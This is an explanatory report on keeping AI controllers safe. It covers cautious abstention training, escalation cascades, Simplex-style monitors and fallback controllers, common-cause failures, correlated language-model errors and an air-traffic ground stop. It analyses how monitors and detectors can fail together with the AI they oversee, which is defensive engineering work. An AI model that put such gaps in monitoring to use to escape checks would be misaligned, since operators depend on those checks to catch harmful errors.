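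Arora and colleagues trained two small language models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. They used five values of c at once and added a sentence to each problem saying how cautious to be, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger model had an error rate of 79.1 per cent with the least cautious instruction and 8.9 per cent with the most cautious. Its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. In one case it derived an equation with no whole-number solution, noted that the problem required one and answered "I don't know".

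This is a large improvement, but the cautious version still makes too many errors for the penalties its setting represents. Since the bold version was wrong 79.1 per cent of the time, it was right at most 20.9 per cent of the time, and the cautious version at most 17.8 per cent. So at least a third of the answers that the cautious version still gave were wrong, when a threshold of 0.8 should allow no more than a fifth. If an abstention carries a penalty of 1 and an error a penalty of 5, the average penalty per problem is about 3.96 for the bold version and at least 1.18 for the cautious one. A program that always printed "I don't know" would average 1, so the user would be slightly better off without the model on these problems, though it might well be worth using on easier ones.

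Arora and colleagues also compared GracefulRL with training that rewards calibration. In that method, the model states a confidence q with each answer and loses (1 − q)² if it is right or q² if it is wrong. The average loss is smallest when q equals the true probability of being right. The system then abstains whenever q is below a chosen threshold. GracefulRL gave more correct answers at a given error rate. With calibration training, the larger model's accuracy began to fall while its calibration was still improving, and the smaller model only gave confidences of 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

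The caution partly carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, the larger model's score for abstaining correctly rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. A standard chat model of the same size scored 0.590.

Minesweeper tests a series of decisions. The player uncovers squares on a six-by-six grid, and uncovering a mine ends the game. Avoiding the mines without finishing the board counts as a fallback. The table gives the results on 500 new boards.

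| Training | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary policy gradient (RLOO), c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Caution improved the success rate at two of the three settings. Arora and colleagues suggest that a model trained to avoid mines reaches positions from which the board is easier to finish. The model rewarded only for success made more errors late in the game, when a gamble was its only remaining chance of a reward. The ten-point gain at c = 0.5 is too large to attribute to the choice of boards, but it could partly reflect luck in training, because there was only one run for each value of c.

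Minesweeper also makes caution relatively easy to learn, because every board in the experiment could be solved without guessing and a player could always pass a turn safely by choosing a square that was already visible. A robot carrying a load may have no safe way to pass. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks, and they acknowledge that the right fallback can be hard to specify. Their highest value of c was 0.8, and the collapse in the maze suggests that 0.999 would be much harder.

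### A cascade that escalates under noise

A system can pass doubtful cases to a second model instead of abstaining. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) presents such a cascade for crop insurance in Kenya, where farmers send in photographs of their maize. If the system classes a damaged crop as healthy, the farmer gets no payout, so missing damage is worse than a false alarm.

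The first model estimates the probability of damage. If the probability is below 0.5, the system classes the crop as healthy. Otherwise a specialist model classifies the cause as drought or weeds. The specialist is about the same size as the first model but uses a sharper image. Hagbe and colleagues wanted to catch at least 95 per cent of damaged crops.

They then added noise to the first model's images to imitate a poor phone camera, while the specialist still received clean ones. In their main test on 3,571 photographs, the share sent to the specialist rose from 85.6 to 96.8 per cent, and the share of damaged crops that the system caught rose from 96.9 to 99.7 per cent. At these rates, an insurer with 10,000 photographs could skip the specialist for 1,440 of them when the first model's images were clean, but for only 320 when they were noisy. The insurer would therefore need enough specialist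 capacity for almost every case, which is much harder to arrange if people do the second stage.

Hagbe and colleagues call this a safe way to fail, and it is safer for farmers with damaged crops. But it reduces accuracy as well as efficiency, because the specialist can output only "drought" or "weeds" and so misdiagnoses every healthy crop that reaches it. The first model recognised 45.5 per cent of healthy crops from clean images and 11 per cent from noisy ones, so the system misdiagnosed 89 per cent of healthy crops when the images were noisy.

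The increase in safety is also less certain than it looks. In a later test with the same type of noise, 92.6 per cent of photographs went to the specialist, but the share of damaged crops caught fell from 97.8 to 97.6 per cent. In the main test, a single model with no second stage also caught more damage under noise, up from 91.2 to 97.3 per cent. This suggests that the noise led both systems to classify healthy crops as damaged. A fault that made damaged crops look healthy, such as a filter that turned yellow leaves green, could cause the cascade to send too few cases to the specialist.

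### When the detector fails with the model

A flood or a dirty camera that causes a model to make mistakes can also disable the safeguard meant to catch them. When Hagbe and colleagues gave the specialist model noisy images too, its score for identifying drought fell from 0.893 to 0.569, so escalating cases to it no longer produced dependable answers. They considered using the first model's uncertainty to decide which cases to escalate, but warned that its uncertainty estimates might become unreliable when they were most needed.

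Undetected errors can be concentrated in rare conditions if the detector is less reliable in them. Suppose the chlorine controller makes a dangerous error in 1 per cent of ordinary hours and a detector catches 90 per cent of these errors, so that errors go undetected in 0.1 per cent of ordinary hours. In floods, which make up 1 per cent of all hours, the controller is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the detector still caught 90 per cent of errors, it would miss them in 4 per cent of flood hours. If it caught only 30 per cent, it would miss them in 28 per cent of flood hours, and floods would account for almost three-quarters of all undetected errors.

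This is a good reason not to assume that a detector will catch errors at its usual rate in unusual conditions. A detector that catches 30 per cent of errors is still better than none, as long as the operator doesn't give the controller more freedom because of it. Some detectors are also less likely than others to fail when the model does. A model's own confidence comes from the same inputs and training as its answer, so it is likely to fail at the same time. A separate meter for organic matter, with a fixed limit above which the AI stops setting the dose, doesn't depend on the model, though it can have faults of its own.

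The water company can look for errors the detector misses by having staff take samples at random times during floods, including when the detector has raised no alarm. Thirty samples without a dangerous dose would show only that the rate of missed errors was below about 10 per cent. But if the true rate were 28 per cent, the first ten samples would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous dose, and the operator could stop relying on the detector before the flood ended.

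## Handing control to a simpler system

An alarm at the water works is of little use unless something can take over the dosing. The works can hold the last trusted dose for an hour, or shut off the water until the storage tank runs out. It could also keep a simpler controller that engineers understand well enough to trust, and switch to that controller whenever the AI comes close to causing harm.

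### The Simplex architecture

Sha (2001), a computer scientist, described this approach as "using simplicity to control complexity". Its best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to test new controllers safely on critical equipment. At the water works it would have four parts:

1. A capable but unproven controller. The AI proposes a dose based on the flow, the cloudiness and the remaining chlorine.
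2. A simple, verified controller. It adds a fixed amount of chlorine per litre, plus a little more when the chlorine reading is low, and engineers have shown that it keeps the water safe from a known range of starting conditions.
3. A monitor. It works out what condition the water would be in if the pump carried out the AI's command.
4. A switching rule. If the simple controller might not be able to recover from that condition, it takes over immediately.

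The simple controller doesn't have to perform as well as the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point and distinguishes an AI's capability from its authority. The AI can propose any dose, but it controls the pump only while the monitor's conditions hold. The simple controller may waste chlorine and make the water taste worse, as long as it keeps the water safe.

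In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the logic with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they have verified. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A checker then reads through the result once. If it finds an item out of order, or if the fast program runs out of time, bubble sort sorts the list instead. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, while bubble sort could take 500 billion. The user always gets a correctly sorted list, however bad the fast program is, and usually gets it quickly.

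A dose of chlorine is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody knows the ideal dose when the AI chooses one. In Sha's solution, the monitor checks only that the plant would still be recoverable after a command, which is easier than checking that the command is right. It rejects any command that might make the plant unrecoverable and allows the rest.

This also helps with retraining. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a more complex AI doesn't make the safety mechanism harder to verify, and that engineers don't have to verify the mechanism again when they change the AI. The water company could retrain its AI controller every month, and its evidence about the monitor and the simple controller would still be valid. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the AI itself. If the AI made the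 monitor intervene every hour, the simple controller would be in charge much of the time.

Sha says engineers using this design must verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the switch, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for. If the AI and the simple controller shared a computer, for example, the AI could use up the memory and stop both.

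### Switching while recovery is still possible

A monitor that waits until the water breaks a safety limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to act at the last point where recovery is still possible, which usually comes well before the safety limit.

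Suppose the water leaving the works must contain at least 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and normally contains 0.6. The AI sets the dose too low, and the level falls by 0.02 a minute. If the simple controller takes over and raises the dose, the extra chlorine takes ten minutes to reach the outlet, and the level falls by another 0.2 before then. So the switch has to happen at 0.4 or above. At 0.3 the water is still acceptable, but the level will drop to 0.1 whatever the simple controller does.

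### The timing condition

The same requirement can be expressed in terms of time:

detection time + switching time + recovery time < time the hazard takes to develop

Suppose badly dosed water takes 20 minutes to reach the nearest customers. The monitor raises an alarm only after three bad readings in a row, because single readings are often wrong. The works then needs one minute to close the valve on the main and eight minutes to flush out the bad water that has already passed it.

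If the probe takes a reading every two minutes, the alarm takes up to 6 minutes and the whole response takes 6 + 1 + 8 = 15 minutes, leaving five to spare. If it takes one every five minutes, the response takes 15 + 1 + 8 = 24 minutes, and some customers receive unsafe water. The interval has to be shorter than (20 − 9)/3 minutes, or 3 minutes 40 seconds.

These are worst cases, in which the fault begins just after a reading. If it begins just before one, the third bad reading comes ten minutes later and the slower probe gets through in 19 minutes. About one fault in five would begin close enough to the next reading for the slower probe to get through, so a single successful drill could give the company false confidence.

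The company could keep the slower probe and raise the alarm after two bad readings, which would cut the worst case to 19 minutes but cause more false alarms. If one good reading in 100 looks bad, and these mistakes are independent, two readings in a row will look bad about once every 35 days. With three readings two minutes apart, this would happen about once in four years. The faster probe is clearly better if the company can afford it.

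### Command limits, interlocks and separate safety systems

Simplex is easy to confuse with two other kinds of protection. One is a *command limit*, which restricts each command regardless of the plant's condition. For example, the works could limit the dose to between 0.5 and 3 milligrams per litre, so that if the AI commanded 8, the pump would deliver 3. This costs little and stops extreme commands. But it would still allow a dose of 0.5 during a flood, when that dose would leave the water almost untreated.

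An *interlock* blocks an action unless some other condition holds. For example, a chlorine pump can't run unless water is flowing past it. Sha mentions a similar need in the pump that lets a patient press a button for more painkiller after surgery. Too much of the drug can kill, and nobody can verify how the patient will use the button, so the pump has to stay safe whatever the patient does. Such pumps usually enforce a waiting time between doses.

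Rules like these have to fit the equipment. Zhong and colleagues tested a control framework in simulation where the fixed check on the learned model's actions has separate limits for each type of robot, because a stopping distance that is safe for one may be too short for another. Two waterworks with different pipes would also need different limits.

A separate safety system has its own sensors and its own means of acting. Canadian nuclear regulation requires power plants to keep safety systems completely separate from control systems, as Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum note in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. In a basic Simplex design, the AI, the monitor and the simple controller may all read the same chlorine probe, so slime on that probe could give all three a false reading. An independent shut-off would have its own probe and valve, and would close the valve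 whenever the probe's reading was out of range. It couldn't keep the town supplied, though, so the simple controller should still act first.

### Uses in aviation and elsewhere

The Boeing 777 is Sha's main example of the principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller is based on the rules developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle. The secondary controller counts as simple partly because engineers knew from long use how the older rules behave.

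The unproven controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At that rate, it would have hit the ground in less than nine more seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system took control, levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun fitting the system less than two years earlier. It intervenes only when a crash is close, which is how a Simplex monitor should behave.

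Hobbs and colleagues also list uses in road vehicles, air traffic control, spacecraft and robot arms, although many of these don't go by the name of run-time assurance. Applying the idea to learned controllers is newer. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* gives practical details for two systems with learned components and warns that engineers have to design the switching rule afresh for each use. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a review of AI that controls networks, describes run-time assurance as the layer that such systems still lack. The aircraft record is good evidence that the pattern can work, but engineers understand the physics of those aircraft extremely well, so other industries can't assume the same results.

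### A traffic controller that loses its language model

*SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) measures in simulation what happens when part of an AI traffic-light controller for a four-way junction stops working. Every 30 seconds, a learned controller chooses one of eight permitted patterns of green lights, based on queues and waiting times. A language model reads messages, such as a report of an ambulance travelling from north to south, and turns each one into 16 ones and zeros that mark which traffic movements deserve priority. The language model never sets the lights. If it times out or loses its connection, the software replaces its output with 16 zeros and the controller carries on without priorities.

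Payra and colleagues then made the language model fail at random in a chosen share of the simulated runs.

| Runs in which the language model failed | Average wait for emergency vehicles | Average wait for all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| 10 per cent | 28.4 seconds | 76.8 seconds |
| 50 per cent | 47.9 seconds | 76.2 seconds |
| All | 72.4 seconds | 74.9 seconds |

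When the language model fails completely, the system degrades gracefully for ordinary drivers, who wait slightly less because the junction no longer holds them back for ambulances. But emergency vehicles wait three times as long. A city that monitored only the average wait would see this failure as a small improvement.

The fallback still did better than lights on a fixed timetable, which in the same paper made emergency vehicles wait 91 seconds on average and all vehicles 108. But the fallback is the same learned controller without one of its inputs, not the simple, verified controller that Simplex calls for, so a fault in the learned controller would affect both modes.

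The test also covered only missing outputs. A language model that gave priority to the wrong road would still produce 16 valid ones and zeros, so the fallback would never start. Even for missing outputs, the two middle rows add little information, because their emergency figures are weighted averages of the top and bottom rows.

Some of the other numbers are doubtful. Payra and colleagues report that 99.2 per cent of emergency vehicles waited less than a minute with the language model working and 84.7 per cent without it. They say they calculated these shares from 50 observations, which can't produce either percentage. The large gap in emergency waiting times is probably real within the simulation, since removing the priority information should have that effect, but its size on a real street is unknown.

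### The cost of switching early

One objection to Simplex is that a cautious monitor loses much of the AI's benefit. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that a safe switching rule can only be as good as the engineers' description of the conditions from which the simple controller can recover. If they aren't sure where those conditions end, they have to make the system switch well before that point.

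In the chlorine example, the works had to switch at 0.4 because the level was falling by 0.02 a minute. If the engineers can't rule out a fall of 0.04 a minute, they have to switch at 0.6. That is the normal level, so the AI would almost never be in control.

Engineers can reduce this waste by preparing more than one simple controller, which widens the range of conditions from which at least one can recover. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes designs in which the safe and the complex controllers share information to avoid unnecessary fallbacks. Hobbs and colleagues also discuss filters that change the AI's command as little as safety allows. If the AI commands 0.8 milligrams per litre and the lowest recoverable dose is 1.1, a filter delivers 1.1 and leaves the AI in control. However, filters can "chatter", or switch rapidly back and forth.

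If none of these gets the switching point well below 0.6, the company should ask whether it needs the AI at all. The objection is serious for AI that brings only a small improvement, but weaker where the AI does much better than the simple controller in ordinary conditions and those conditions are far from the edge.

### A monitor with the wrong model of the plant

More worryingly, the monitor may switch too late because its model of the equipment is wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, explain that the original design relies on a fixed model of how the equipment behaves, which physical damage can make inaccurate. In one of their examples, a cart balances a pole, and damage to its wheels increases friction, so the old safe range may no longer apply.

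A flood could do the same at the water works. Suppose the monitor is built for a chlorine level that falls by at most 0.02 a minute, but organic matter from the flood makes it fall by 0.04. The monitor switches to the simple controller at 0.4, and the level falls by another 0.4 before the extra chlorine arrives. The water then reaches the outlet with no chlorine in it, even though the AI, the simple controller and the switch all worked as built.

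RSimplex adds a second monitor that continuously estimates how far the plant's behaviour departs from the model. If the gap passes a threshold, control switches even if the plant still looks safe. The replacement controller is also designed to tolerate a changed plant. At the works, this monitor might detect the faster fall after two minutes, when the level was 0.52. Switching to the simple controller alone would still be too late then, because the level would drop to 0.12, so the works would have to shut off the water instead.

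The mathematical guarantee in RSimplex also has conditions. Wang and colleagues assume that engineers know in advance how much the damage could change the plant's behaviour, and that no sensor or actuator fails. A slime-coated probe or a blocked dosing pump would break the second assumption, which is a strong reason to add the independent shut-off with its own probe.

### Falling back from language models

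The shopping assistant can use a version of Sha's sorting system. Before the shopper sees a recommendation, ordinary software checks that the product exists, is in stock at the stated price and appears in a table of chargers that fit the phone. If a check fails, or the assistant takes longer than three seconds, the shopper sees keyword search results instead. The shop can make the checks strict because an unnecessary switch is only slightly less convenient for the shopper. The timing condition hardly matters because a slow switch will, at worst, make the shopper impatient.

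But a simple fallback isn't safe for every purpose. A keyword search for "nut-free cake" could return a cake whose description says the bakery can't guarantee it is nut-free. For allergies, the shop should still fall back to the manufacturer's label.

The checks also cover only what is in the shop's database. If the assistant adds that a charger is fine to leave under a pillow overnight, the checks miss the error because the product, price and compatibility are all still correct. Engineers can measure how close a chlorine level is to its limit, but there is usually no comparable measure for a sentence. A monitor could use the model's confidence or a second model's assessment, which might catch some mistakes, but neither provides a boundary that engineers can verify.

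*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes the same difficulty with AI agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems. A gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is right is still probabilistic and depends on how well the developers have calibrated the system that makes it.

Developers can reduce the problem by giving the language model a narrower job, as the traffic controller does with its 16 ones and zeros. In the benefit system, a language model could copy the income, dates and household size from a claim form, and ordinary software could then calculate the payment from the published rules. That software could reject a negative income or a future date of birth and send the form to a caseworker. But if the model misread an income of £1,700 as £1,200, the software would accept it, because both are ordinary incomes. Someone would have to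 compare the number with the form to catch that mistake.

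## Redundancy and failures with a common cause

The simple controller at the waterworks is useful only if it still runs when the AI goes wrong. Likewise, a spare probe, a second AI provider or a backup telephone line has to work when the original fails. Engineers call these spares *redundancy*, and how much they help depends on how often they fail at the same time as the parts they replace.

### The arithmetic of voting

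Suppose the works has three chlorine probes, each wrong 1 per cent of the time, and acts on a reading only if at least two of them agree. The vote can mislead the works only when two or three probes are wrong together. If the probes fail independently, the probability of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 per cent. Three mediocre probes then perform like one that is more than 30 times better.

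But all three probes sit in the same water. If slime coats one, it probably coats the others too, and the vote confirms a false reading. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly separate components fail for the same reason.

Engineers often describe common-cause failures with a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that also affect its spare. Suppose two shut-off valves each fail to close once in 1,000 attempts. If they fail independently, they should fail together once in a million attempts. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut, the valves fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, or about 100 times as often.

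A third valve wouldn't help much. All three would fail independently only once in a billion attempts, but a power cut would still disable them all once in 10,000. A spring that closes one valve when the power fails would help far more. The earlier calculation for the chlorine controller and its blocking device also assumed independent failures. If a tenth of the controller's dangerous errors had causes that also disabled the device, a dangerous dose would get through about once in 10,000 hours instead of once in a million.

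American air traffic control provides two examples. In January 2023, a damaged data file disrupted the system that sends safety notices to pilots. Technicians switched to a backup, but it also failed when it tried to read the same data, according to a person familiar with the review in Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by* (2023). In September 2025, cuts to two fibre-optic cables disabled both the primary and secondary data paths for radar and radio around Dallas, according to an airline executive's letter in CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The FAA said that L3Harris, the contractor that runs its telecommunications network, had failed to make sure the redundant equipment worked.

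### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Identical copies of a program have the same bugs, so running three copies gives no protection against those bugs. One proposed remedy was to have separate teams write the program from the same specification and use the majority result. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs.

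The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

Voting still helped. The published counts imply that two or more versions in a randomly chosen trio would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, while a single version would fail on about 700, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the trio would have failed on only about one input in a million. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against assuming independence, but not against using several versions.

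Programs can fail together even if their programmers make no mistake in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two chlorine controllers are each wrong in 0.1 per cent of ordinary hours and 40 per cent of flood hours, and floods make up 1 per cent of all hours. Each controller is wrong about 0.5 per cent of the time. An engineer who squared that figure would expect both to be wrong in 0.0025 per cent of hours. But even if their errors within a flood are independent, both are wrong in 16 per cent of flood hours, which brings the overall figure to 0.16 per cent, 64 times the engineer's estimate.

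### Language models make similar mistakes

Companies train language models on overlapping text, so we should expect the models to make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

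Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Buying the two best models on the market is therefore unlikely to provide independence.

Part of the correlation may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, all the models that answer correctly will be marked wrong together. Multiple-choice questions also leave fewer ways to be wrong than open-ended work does. An agency therefore can't use the 60 per cent figure to predict how often two models will make the same mistake on its own claim forms. It would have to give both models the same sample of forms and count the mistakes they share.

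Voting can miss an error that several models share, because it relies on disagreement to reveal errors. Suppose a benefits agency asks three models how much of a claimant's student grant counts as income. If two make different mistakes and the third is right, no two answers match and the claim goes to a caseworker. If two make the same mistake, the wrong answer wins by two votes to one, and the agency may trust it more than it would trust a single model's answer.

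### Switching between AI providers

A shop that rents a model over the internet can set up *failover*, in which software sends requests to a second provider when the first one fails. After an error or a timeout, the software usually retries once or twice before switching. It later sends a few requests to the first provider to check whether it has recovered.

If two providers are each unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time and their outages are independent, both will be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause that affects both, the figure rises to about four and a half hours.

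Reports of simultaneous outages are a poor guide to how large that share is. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all had problems on the same morning. TechCrunch suggested, without establishing either explanation, that they might have had a common infrastructure problem or that people who couldn't use ChatGPT had overloaded the other two. The second would be a particular problem for failover, because each customer who switched to a backup would add to the load on the remaining provider.

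The evidence of a shared cause is much better for the outage of 18 November 2025, when many users couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude. Both used Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare explained in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection software. Cloudflare sent the file to machines across its network, where it exceeded a built-in limit and crashed the software. A shop with contracts for both models might have seen them as independent, although a failure at a third company could make both unreachable.

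Failover can also fail because nobody has used it for months. The password for the second provider may have expired, or the shop's spending limit there may be too low for full traffic. Suppose such faults arise once a year on average, and the shop finds them only by testing. With one test a year, the backup will be out of order about 37 per cent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 4 per cent and weekly tests to about 1 per cent. Sending a small share of ordinary requests to the second provider all the time would be better still, because the shop would learn about most faults within hours.

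A successful switch to a backup model can still reduce quality without raising an alarm. Developers adjust and test their instructions on one model, and another may interpret them differently. If the benefit system's usual model reads 03/04/2026 on a form as 3 April, and the backup reads it as 4 March, the agency may pay a month too much to people whose claims arrive during the outage, and the uptime record won't show the error. The agency should test the backup to the same standard as the main model, record which model read each form, and, until the main model returns, hold any decisions it can't check.

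### Protective equipment that acts everywhere at once

A backup can work as designed for its owner and still harm everyone else. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2025), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes an example in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. The line's protective equipment repeatedly tried to restore it, and the voltage dipped briefly six times within 82 seconds.

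Data centres have batteries that carry them through a voltage dip, and generators for longer interruptions. At many of these sites, the control equipment counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the data centre to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. This is sensible for a single data centre, because several dips in a row may precede a blackout. But so many data centres had similar rules that about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid almost at once.

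Grid operators prepare mainly for the sudden loss of a power station, which leaves too little supply. In this case, supply suddenly exceeded demand, and both frequency and voltage rose. Operators had to disconnect voltage-supporting equipment to bring the voltage down. The grid coped, but a larger loss could have been dangerous, and the Iberian blackout nine months later showed how excessive voltage can cascade.

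The local failure of the lightning protection became a regional event because the data centres had similar settings, much as a shared response to lost communications may have stopped Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan. If some data centres had switched to backup power after three dips, some after five and some after seven, fewer would have disconnected from the grid at the same time. But each owner has little reason to accept more dips than its neighbours, so a grid operator or regulator probably has to set the rule.

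The Virginia event also illustrates how AI and infrastructure depend on each other. Pendleton and colleagues point out that infrastructure increasingly uses AI, while AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. Suppose a power company uses an AI model to plan how to restore supply after a blackout, and the model runs in a data centre inside the area that has lost power. The data centre's generators may run for a day or two, but the telephone network between it and the control room could fail sooner. The company might then be unable to use the model until power returned, so it needs a restoration plan that its staff have practised carrying out without the model.

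### The air-traffic ground stop of 13 November 2026

The most disruptive recent failure of redundancy in the United States happened in ordinary telecommunications equipment. L3Harris was replacing a copper line with fibre-optic cable at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The work required a new router to pass messages between the newer and older parts of the FAA's network.

FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the preliminary account that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. A technician first tried to install the router on 21 October and gave up. When he returned on 13 November, a fault in the main fibre-optic line prevented the router from configuring itself properly. Unaware of the fault, he forced the installation through. This set off a cascade on the backup copper line, and a flood of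 messages spread across the network.

According to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the problem began at around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made its older equipment unstable. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft between airports, and at several facilities that handle approaches and departures. Controllers reported intermittent signals on both primary and backup lines (Associated Press, *FAA leader faces Congress*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A backup line protects against a cut cable, but much less against a flood of messages that can travel along both lines.

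The FAA halted traffic in Chicago first. At 3:54 p.m. it stopped departures across the country, according to The Korea Times' *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic control communications outage* (2026). Arab News' *Flights halted at airports across US* reports that the FAA's notice cited "extraordinary circumstances" and "reasons of safety". Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, and the FAA let life-saving, law-enforcement and military flights continue. But controllers couldn't rely on the remaining signals, and every departure would have added an aircraft they might be unable to see or contact.

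Halting departures was a graceful response to the fault because aircraft on the ground could wait, which left the working equipment for those already in the air. About 3,500 of these landed safely, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). But the halt made passengers miss weddings and connections, and the network's design had made the disruption much larger than one faulty installation should have caused.

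Air traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., about four hours and 20 minutes after the national stop began, which is consistent with the Transportation Department's figure of about four hours. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) gives nearly five hours, which fits better if the count starts when the network problem began. By either count, it was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

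Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, though the FAA cautions that not all of these cancellations resulted from the ground stop. Cancellations exceeded 18,000 over three days, and the disruption affected over 1.5 million passengers. The weekend disruption was so severe partly because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places when flights resumed.

### Competing accounts of the router failure

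The main parties agree that a router installation in Arkansas led to a flood of messages, but not on who or what was at fault.

Bedford called it a bad installation on a faulty line. A day later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and caused a "loop of data", according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. He said the router itself was sound. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre, and said it had asked a router manufacturer to modify its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, believed the device had worked as the installer configured it, and said nobody had asked it for a software update. Cisco, which made the older routers, had not commented by 1 December.

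These explanations are partly compatible. A line fault could have led to a bad configuration that exposed an incompatibility earlier installations had never triggered. But each company has an interest in what gets blamed, and so does the FAA, which was asking Congress for more money to modernise its systems.

On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and audit the FAA's oversight. The department's preliminary review had raised questions about testing before installation, installation and network monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Duffy complained that L3Harris had not handed over its logs. The company replied that FAA officials had been able to read them at its headquarters since 14 November. The exact cause remains uncertain until an independent investigator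 publishes findings.

Nobody has presented evidence that AI caused the failure. The FAA was introducing an AI tool called SMART, which helps identify problems and reroute aircraft, but it only sends recommendations to the control centres. Duffy said SMART played no role in the failure.

Earlier installations had made this one seem safer than it was. Contractors had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without trouble. By the rule of three, 68 successes put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 4.4 per cent. The FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, so that record alone couldn't rule out more than 150 similar failures. L3Harris had also completed thousands of similar upgrades, which is reassuring about its general methods but less so about this combination of new router, old router and faulty line.

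Duffy said the department had expected work at such a remote site to have little or no effect on national air traffic, which is why the technician was doing it on a busy Friday afternoon. The FAA usually schedules work at its major control facilities for the night. Bedford said the event revealed a design flaw and that the FAA had taken steps to address it.

### Other November outages and the claim about AI-driven patching

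The ground stop was one of several large outages within about a week. Microsoft's email had failed a few days earlier. JPMorgan Chase's banking services went down on Monday 16 November. Apple, the hotel company Marriott and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages the next day. The table uses the explanations collected in the Los Angeles Times' *It's not fine* and the later findings on the ground stop.

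| Organisation | Stated cause | Evidence that a hurried security patch was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect that overwhelmed servers under certain loads | None in the company's explanation |
| FAA | A router installation during the replacement of a copper line | None. The old line was due to go out of service. |
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug | Second-hand reports from unnamed people in banking |
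| NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance | Second-hand reports of a botched patch |
| Apple | An internal update | Unclear, because Apple did not explain the update |

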